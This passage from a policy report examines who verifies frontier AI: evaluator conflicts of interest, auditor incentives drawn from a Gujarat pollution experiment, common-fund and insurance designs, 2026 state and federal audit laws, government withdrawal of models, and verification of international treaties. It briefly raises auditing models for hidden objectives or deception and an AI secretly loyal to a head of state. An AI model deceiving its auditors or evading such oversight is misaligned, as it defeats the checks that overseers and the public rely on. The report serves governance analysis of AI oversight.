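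Disclosure makes this less damning, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for the story about the job talks, and AEF-1 has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose potential conflicts. Even if every reader knows that an evaluator hopes to work at Anthropic next year, the evaluator still has a reason to be tactful about the company now.

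Goodfire, the fourth of OpenAI's evaluators along with METR, has ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work might make OpenAI's models safer, but the bank could not treat it as an independent audit.

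### Whether outside evaluation mainly helps developers

Some critics think that verifiers serve the companies they check. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations can prevent harm only if somebody must act on the results, and that no law required this. It also argues that developers should have to show that their research is safe, but that evaluators relieve them of this burden, so they can carry on until an outsider proves that a particular model is dangerous.

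The essay also claims that evaluators depend too heavily on developers to criticise them. Companies control whether and when evaluators get access, and insiders reportedly told the essay's author that they would lose it if they spoke out. The essay quotes METR's chief executive saying that METR's earlier work did not provide "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal permission to raise the alarm.

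Several commenters object. One says that regulations already exist in Europe and several American states, and that evaluators' work helped pass them. Another thinks a law requiring evaluations is easier to pass when competent evaluators are already working, because legislators only have to make a voluntary practice compulsory. On the revolving door, this commenter says that financial regulators also hire from the firms they regulate, since few other people understand the business. The commenter would rather critics cite particular bad decisions, and finds evaluators' fear of losing access a much more convincing criticism than a list of their former employers.

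The evaluators present their work as a modest addition to other kinds of oversight. Transluce writes that embedded assessments cannot replace public transparency and accountability, and it still does research that doesn't require a developer's permission. METR's terms have improved since its chief executive's remark, because it can now at least disclose when a redaction matters.

The essay recommends ControlAI as an alternative to evaluators, with whom it competes for attention and donations, but the essay's argument about incentives does not depend on that. An evaluation can uncover real problems and also make a developer look more responsible than it is. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. It would help to know how often developers have ended or reduced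 an evaluator's access after an unfavourable report, but the public evidence so far is mostly anonymous complaints and a few cases in which evaluators criticised a developer and were invited back.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Those with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years, and published the results in 2013.

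They divided 473 factories into two groups at random. For 240 of them, nothing changed. For the other 233, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Engineers revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' readings.
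- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented or adjusted them. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

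Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory had not chosen them. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest people.

The factories also polluted less, with emissions falling by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations across all pollutants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In a related experiment, the same researchers increased the number of government inspections at randomly chosen factories, and average pollution hardly changed. Giving the people who check factories better incentives reduced pollution much more than adding inspections did.

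The researchers tested most of the changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The repeat measurements may have been essential, because even without a client to please, unchecked auditors could have saved effort by inventing readings.

This would be harder to copy for AI. A second engineer can climb the same chimney and get a similar reading. Two competent teams may disagree about whether a model has a hidden objective, and they have no true value to check their answers against. The Gujarat regulator could also fine or close a factory. If only four organisations can evaluate an advanced model, a developer could stay on good terms with all four. The method would suit more routine work, such as searching the bank's payments code for faults, where a second team can confirm what the first one missed.

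Unlike most other remedies, the random draw takes the choice of auditor away from the factory without giving it to anybody else. Somebody still decides which auditors are on the list, but no official can send a friendly auditor to one factory and a hostile one to another.

### Paying through a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues want a similar separation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI against set criteria. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. One body would decide which IVOs are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. The company could object to the evaluator over a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but could not pick a replacement.

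Evaluators would submit plans in advance and be paid for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. This avoids rewarding false alarms, but it brings back the risk that evaluators will skip the tedious parts. Kalkar and colleagues would have the designating body review a mix of random and high-risk evaluations. They would also slip simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work where feasible, as the bank might plant faults among its weekly changes.

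It matters that companies are compelled to pay, because a voluntary fund leaves them in charge. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, and the trust, rather than Meta, employs its members. But the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust. By contrast, the American agency that oversees company auditors, which Congress created after the Enron scandal, collects fees that listed companies must pay by law.

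Money for independent assessments should be easy to find. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The upper figure is more than three times the amount METR sought from donors for its three main areas of work.

A common fund would reduce capture by developers, since a lenient evaluator would gain nothing from pleasing them. But it would give the administrator a great deal of power. If the fund became every evaluator's main source of income, an administrator who disliked one could deny it work without giving a reason. Companies would also have a strong motive to influence the administrator, since one friendly official could help them more than a dozen friendly auditors.

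Kalkar and colleagues anticipate much of this. They propose published rules, a committee whose members serve fixed terms, outside budget approval, and yearly financial audits. They also separate the decision about who qualifies from the one about who gets each job, although the administrator would sit within the designating body. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one clearinghouse for both accreditation and funding, which looks riskier.

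A lottery among qualified evaluators would limit the administrator's power further. Kalkar and colleagues allow for rotation but mostly want the administrator to match evaluators to jobs by expertise, security and past performance. This should produce better evaluations, but it would also give the administrator more discretion. One compromise would be to shortlist evaluators by merit for each kind of work and then draw from the list at random.

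### Requiring developers to insure

Another proposal is to put the verifier's own money at risk. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that under most plans for IVOs, developers would select and pay them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that accepted a flattering assessment would have to pay when the model caused damage, so it would want an accurate one, and it could charge careless developers more. The rating agencies, by contrast, did not have to cover the losses when the mortgage securities they had rated AAA failed.

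Insurers may also invest in safety when individual companies would not. LawAI, the same institute's website, gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner ignores that benefit, but an insurer that covers most of the street saves money on every house. Similarly, an insurer that covered all the leading developers would gain from research that made all their models safer. This benefit depends on one insurer having most of the market, so it is greatest when insurance is most concentrated.

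Limits on what an insurer can pay weaken its incentive to prevent large losses. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the policy pays out at most $5 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $5 million a year, so it wouldn't spend $20 million a year to remove the danger, even though society would save $100 million. A government could raise the minimum cover, but perhaps not enough to match the worst disasters.

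The insurer also has to be able to see the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers often can't tell which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers learned to price the risk without developing good ways to verify and reduce it.

Bond insurers such as Ambac and MBIA had their own money at stake in 2008 because they had promised to cover losses on mortgage securities, but they still made much the same mistake as the rating agencies. Ambac went bankrupt in 2010. An insurer is less likely than a rating agency to flatter a client knowingly, but having its own capital at risk does little to protect it from an error that everybody shares.

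Compulsory insurance would also act as a new regulatory licence, because a developer that no insurer would cover could not operate. A few large insurers might then decide which models the bank could buy, which is close to the oligopoly of underwriters that Catalini and colleagues predict. These insurers would focus on losses that lead to claims, and would have less reason to care about harms that are hard to trace to one company or about a secret loyalty that might never lead to a lawsuit.

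### Grading the audit

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose make it harder to pass off a shallow audit as a thorough one. If the bank's contract required the second level, a supplier could not satisfy it with a report from someone who had only typed questions into the finished product. The levels do not change who pays for an audit or who chooses the auditor.

This would address a worry that Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assessments, raises about voluntary commitments such as the White House accord of September 2026. A developer can hire a firm to examine a narrow set of safeguards, and customers may mistake a favourable result for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also warns against evaluators who helped design the safeguards they assess. A level based on the depth of the audit would not exclude such evaluators. Brundage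 and colleagues treat independence separately from access and want progress on both.

A developer could still look for the most lenient auditor authorised to award the second level. Whoever defines the levels and authorises the auditors would gain influence, particularly if a law or a large group of buyers made one level compulsory. A rule that required the fourth level today would stop every developer from selling, because nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level.

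Higher levels may also bring auditors closer to the companies. An auditor needs deep access over a long period to detect deception, and people who share an office for years tend to become friends. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors who work full time at power plants, and it limits how long each one can stay at a site. The commission employs the inspectors itself and recovers most of its budget from compulsory fees on the industry, so no plant chooses or pays its own inspector. AI companies could use the same arrangement for embedded evaluators, but rotation requires enough qualified people to take over.

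## Does government licensing spread the power to verify or take it over?

A nuclear inspector's report matters because the commission behind it can order a reactor to shut down. Most AI evaluators have no such authority behind them, so a developer that dislikes their findings can publish a reply and release its model anyway. Governments have begun to write laws that give these findings legal consequences. Whoever writes those laws decides who may verify, who must undergo verification, and what happens to a developer after a bad verdict.

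### Private regulators with a government licence

The best-known plan comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who writes *Import AI*. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, and that AI companies be required to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would devise their own methods and compete for customers. Governments would monitor the results and revoke the licence of any regulator that fell short. According to AI Frontiers, supporters think officials understand AI less well than the companies building it, fixed rules soon go out of date, and competition would keep private standards current.

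Suppose a government limits AI payments software to ten wrong payments per million. It licenses several private regulators, and the bank's supplier has to sign up with one. The first regulator demands formal proofs, the second runs thousands of tests, and the third reads the code. If the first is slow or makes unreasonable demands, the supplier can move to the second, so no private regulator has much power over it. The supplier might also move to whichever regulator is most lenient, as the banks did with credit ratings. But if software approved by a lenient regulator sent 20 wrong payments per million, three million payments would contain about 60 errors instead of the 30 the limit allows, and the government would almost certainly notice.

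This works much less well for disasters. If a good regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe to one in 1,000 a year and a lax one lets it rise to one in 100, the lax one still has a 95% chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe. The government couldn't tell the two apart by their results. It would have to judge their methods instead, but the reason for using private regulators was that the government lacked the expertise to do that.

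Even where the plan works, it spreads only part of the power. Many firms can decide how to check, but one government decides what counts as success and which firms stay in business.

### What happened to California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813, a bill on IVOs, on 9 September 2026, although the AI Frontiers essay reported that it had failed. The bill is Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, as the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, announced the signing in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

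The essay was describing an older version of the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes summaries of earlier drafts. Under one draft, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model, though a person suing the developer could have tried to prove otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, so the liability shield did fail, but the bill passed without it.

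The remaining provisions are mild. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write application rules and criteria for designating IVOs. (The statute sets this deadline for the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues give 2028 as the deadline for would-be IVOs to obtain the designation.) No developer has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The agency must also publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

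### The 2026 measures compared

| | California SB 813 | Connecticut HB 5222 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; criteria due by 2028 | Law; pilot from July 2027 | Law; audits from 2028 | Bill before House committees |
| Who licenses verifiers | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection | Nobody | Commerce Department |
| Who must hire one | Nobody | Nobody | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
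| Limit on their number | None | Five | None | None |
| What a verdict does | Counts as evidence in court | Helps a verified company in court | Appears in a redacted public report | Can prompt an emergency order |

Connecticut comes closest to the market that Hadfield and Clark described. Its bill became *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes a four-year project in which companies can earn seals of approval, and Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* gives its starting date as 1 July 2027. A state department may approve up to five entities, and the state's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy must evaluate the pilot, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

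In a statement released by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, Hadfield praised the pilot for turning the idea into a working framework. But applying is voluntary for companies in Connecticut, a large difference from Hadfield and Clark's original plan, which would compel companies to buy oversight.

A limit of five verifiers gives the five little power while nobody needs their seal, even though it sounds like an official oligopoly. Suppose the bank's supplier faces a lawsuit for $10 million and a seal would cut its chance of losing from 40% to 30%. The seal is then worth $1 million to the supplier, apart from any customers it attracts. A verifier that charged more, or demanded favours worth more, would lose the business. If insurers or big buyers began to insist on a seal, the limit would give the five much more power.

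Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does compel developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. From 2028 a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. (In all these measures, "frontier" models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.) The developer picks and pays the auditor, which must have relevant competence and no financial stake in the developer but doesn't need a licence.

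An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally, but the developer sets its own thresholds. If the auditor finds a serious breach, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Even the smallest developer covered by the law takes in about $1.4 million a day. The auditor can embarrass a developer and give the attorney general a reason to act, but the law doesn't let it keep a model off the market.

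New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations that NYU Stern's researchers believe the industry heavily influenced. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, and an Ohio bill would let the attorney general license IVOs that developers could choose to use.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go much further, but it has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026, and it was still pending there in September. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. The largest developers would have to retain an IVO permanently and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer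 could not edit the report first. Somewhat smaller developers would need only an annual audit by an unlicensed firm, much as in Illinois.

An IVO would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable" mitigation of catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Taken literally, this definition would allow a model with expected benefits of $50 billion to pass despite a one in ten chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. Most voters would probably reject that bargain, particularly if the benefits went to other people. The Under Secretary could tighten the test by setting minimum requirements, but otherwise a private firm would make a political judgement about how much danger the public should bear.

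The rules for losing a licence give IVOs a reason to be strict. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had already reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Its safest course would be to report every weakness it could find. But the developer would choose the IVO, and would be reluctant to hire one that reported many weaknesses. It isn't obvious which incentive would be stronger. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on the market and on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry.

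Fathom welcomes the bill as a way to license competing verifiers, but the bill does not guarantee competition. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first one that could take on a client, even if it had not licensed a second. An official who was slow to approve the second, or who wanted to protect a favourite from rivals, could leave every leading developer dependent on one firm. The Under Secretary would also have to approve each IVO's methods before licensing it, so competing firms might end up using similar methods.

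An IVO still couldn't stop a release. If it decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, more than twice the daily revenue of the smallest developer that would have to hire an IVO.

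This division of labour seems sensible. The IVO knows the model but can't act. That power belongs to the Secretary, who has to give reasons that a court can examine. If the IVO kept quiet to please its client, the Secretary could still issue an order.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. Depending on who did the evaluation, this could give a verifier much more power than the FRONTIER Act would. A private evaluator could prevent the government from acting by declining to make the finding, and a developer with influence over the evaluator would also have influence over whether the government acted.

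The FRONTIER Act would also take power from the states. Trahan's office says the bill is meant to pre-empt frontier safety laws such as SB 315, and it would stop states from adding their own rules on auditing or independent verification of catastrophic risk. Developers would no longer face several sets of rules, but if the federal licensing system turned out to be lax or politically biased, Illinois could not require a separate audit.

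The bank would learn very little about its own software from all this. Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these measures concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophes, although far more organisations use AI than build it. They want each finding to apply to a particular version of a system in a particular use, and to lapse when either changes. A federal IVO might be right that a model would not help anyone make a nerve agent, but not know whether the model makes errors such as paying an invoice twice.

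### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had four commitments and no dates, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, and agreed a timetable:

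- By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The commitment does not say who qualifies as an auditor. A company could seemingly satisfy it by hiring METR, a large accounting firm, or a consultancy that helped design the company's safeguards. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

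Four weeks is also very little time to choose an auditor, so companies will probably turn to evaluators they already know, who can start quickly and work in ways they can predict. The accord may still create new demand for auditors, and a later law could build on it. For now the companies hold most of the power, because they choose the auditor and the government can do little about a bad report under the accord itself.

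### How Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models

The government has stronger powers outside the accord, and it used them in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

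Export controls let the Commerce Department require a company to get a licence before supplying certain goods or technology to foreigners. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in August 2022 when it told Nvidia to stop selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. A rule about foreigners can also affect domestic customers, because an online service may have no reliable way to tell them apart. Congress has exempted most decisions under the export control law from the usual requirements of public consultation and judicial review, so the law's safeguards are much weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act.

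Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. No statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. But a developer that has seen the government remove one rival's best products and another rival hold back a release on request will want to know beforehand that officials don't object. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders could not see what would satisfy it.

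Lawfare's description of developers' incentives is persuasive, though one withdrawal and one limited release are a small sample. A company that considered only lost sales would not delay a launch by 30 days to avoid a 19-day withdrawal, even if the withdrawal were certain. But the government could examine a model while the developer was still testing it, which might not delay the launch at all. A withdrawal also does more harm than a delay, because customers have already built on the model. If the bank's agents had run on one of the two withdrawn models, the bank would have had to move them to another model overnight or stop changing its software for nearly three weeks. It might well have preferred a supplier on good terms with Washington after that.

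The episode is mainly an example of state authority. Commerce could force Anthropic to withdraw both models because the law let it restrict exports, and it did not need a verifier's finding to do so. An independent evaluator could not have put the models back on sale by declaring them perfectly safe. Verification would be the source of power if a developer could not sell its model because a trusted body had declined to vouch for it, and officials felt bound to follow that body's judgement.

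Government licensing and the power to verify could merge. If the government examined every leading model before release, it would have access to the models, the standing to judge them, and the power to forbid their release. Developers would then have to pass its tests, even if they thought the tests were badly designed.

The FRONTIER Act would make it harder for the government to order another withdrawal like Anthropic's, but might not prevent one. A federal body could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. An administration that gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, might still be able to use export controls.

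### Public verifiers

Some researchers think governments should do the most sensitive checking themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. They found that the best way to divide the work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check a company's governance and security and test its models from the outside.

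They give three main reasons for public involvement: the scale of the risks, the sensitivity of the information, and the high cost of verifying developers' claims. A public body doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract. It can also combine its test results with secret intelligence about, say, a weapons programme, which a government is unlikely to share with a dozen private firms.

Good public verification would be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff, as it does for nuclear safety and medicines. Three hundred people at $400,000 each would cost $120 million a year. Six companies could cover this with fees of $20 million each, which is within the range that Tech Policy Press suggested for independent assessments. Governments may find it harder to offer such high salaries than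 to raise the money, because few of them pay any engineer that much.

A public verifier that can't keep up may have to rely on the company it supervises. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft on its behalf. Some of them worked on the 737 MAX, and the FAA did not fully understand the plane's new flight-control software when it approved the aircraft. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

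What happened next is a good argument against leaving verification to one government. After the second crash, on 10 March, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and European regulators grounded it on 12 March. The FAA, which had certified it, waited until 13 March. European regulators then insisted on their own review instead of accepting the FAA's. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and Europe cleared it in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023. Some of that delay may have had more to do with trade disputes than with safety. But each regulator could see when another was being unusually lax or slow.

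A single government would have further temptations with AI. It buys AI for its armed forces, so it might approve a system because it found the system useful, or refuse one because the developer had declined a military contract. It might also protect AI that was personally loyal to a head of state, as in Hadshar's scenario, and its decisions would be hard to contradict if the evidence was secret.

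Licensed private verifiers would provide some protection if they could publish what they found and no single official could revoke their licences. Foreign regulators would provide more, since no American president can dismiss them. But they would need real access, and the American government may not want a foreign agency to examine models it regards as strategic assets.

### Verification between states

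A treaty would raise the same difficulty. Suppose two rival states agreed not to widely deploy a very powerful model until experts had judged its risks manageable. Each would fear the other was cheating, so each would want inspections.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification for such rules. The first is security features built into AI chips. The second and third use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. The paper's co-authors include Brundage, who led the proposal for frontier AI auditing.

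The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a state that cheated would have to defeat all of them. If it had a 30% chance of fooling each layer, its chance of fooling all six would be about 0.07%. If one trick worked against all three technical layers, the chance would rise to about 0.8%, which is still low. The 30% is invented, and nobody can yet estimate the real figure because many of these technologies have not been built or tested against a determined opponent.

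Inspections could reveal more than whether a country is complying. Monitoring devices might show where it keeps its best chips, how many are idle, and when a large training run begins. A rival could use this to plan a cyberattack or to guess when a new model would be ready. AI is also easier to steal than most weapons, because someone with access to a model's weights during an inspection might copy them in hours.

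Inspectors' access has served somebody else's purposes before. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspectors' equipment and cover to listen to Iraqi military communications. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq a few weeks earlier, and their targets included units that guarded Iraq's leadership. Iraq's complaint that some of the inspectors were spies had a basis, although Iraq was also hiding things from them.

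Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem prevents many agreements. A state will not disarm unless it can see that its rival is disarming too, but inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also expose the rival's weaknesses, which makes them unsafe for the rival to allow. Methods that reveal only a yes or no, such as the warhead test with neutrons, would help where they work.

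Verification could also give one side leverage. Suppose the chips in every large data centre contained a feature that could shut them down, and one country held the keys. That country could disable its rival's AI in a crisis, or threaten to do so in a trade dispute. A country could exploit even a much weaker feature by raising false alarms and demanding inspections of whatever its rival least wanted to show.

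Baker and colleagues accept that their six layers would need guardrails against abuse and the concentration of power. They limit the scope to operations that use thousands of high-end chips, so the treaty would not cover ordinary companies' computers, and they focus on methods that keep the contents of the work confidential. Another guardrail would be devices that can report a violation but not switch anything off. Both states could also inspect the devices' design, and each could make some of them.

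The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar protections. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another. The inspected state may cover up equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, and the convention's Executive Council can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters vote. No state demanded a surprise inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of one may have deterred cheating, and states may have been reluctant to use a power that others could then use against them.

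Arms control supports the more reassuring argument that a treaty can share the power to inspect without sharing the power to enforce. Inspectors who can't enforce their findings are unlikely to rule anybody. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. The agency could not seize the plutonium or close the reactor. It reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, where five countries each have a veto, and the council did little more than ask North Korea to cooperate.

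North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, which proved the inspectors right. Other governments had had 13 years to act on their warning. An AI treaty might leave them much less time. If a state could gain a decisive lead within a few months of breaking the rules, its rivals would want to agree on their response in advance, and perhaps make part of it automatic. Whoever ran the inspections would then have some of the power to act as well.
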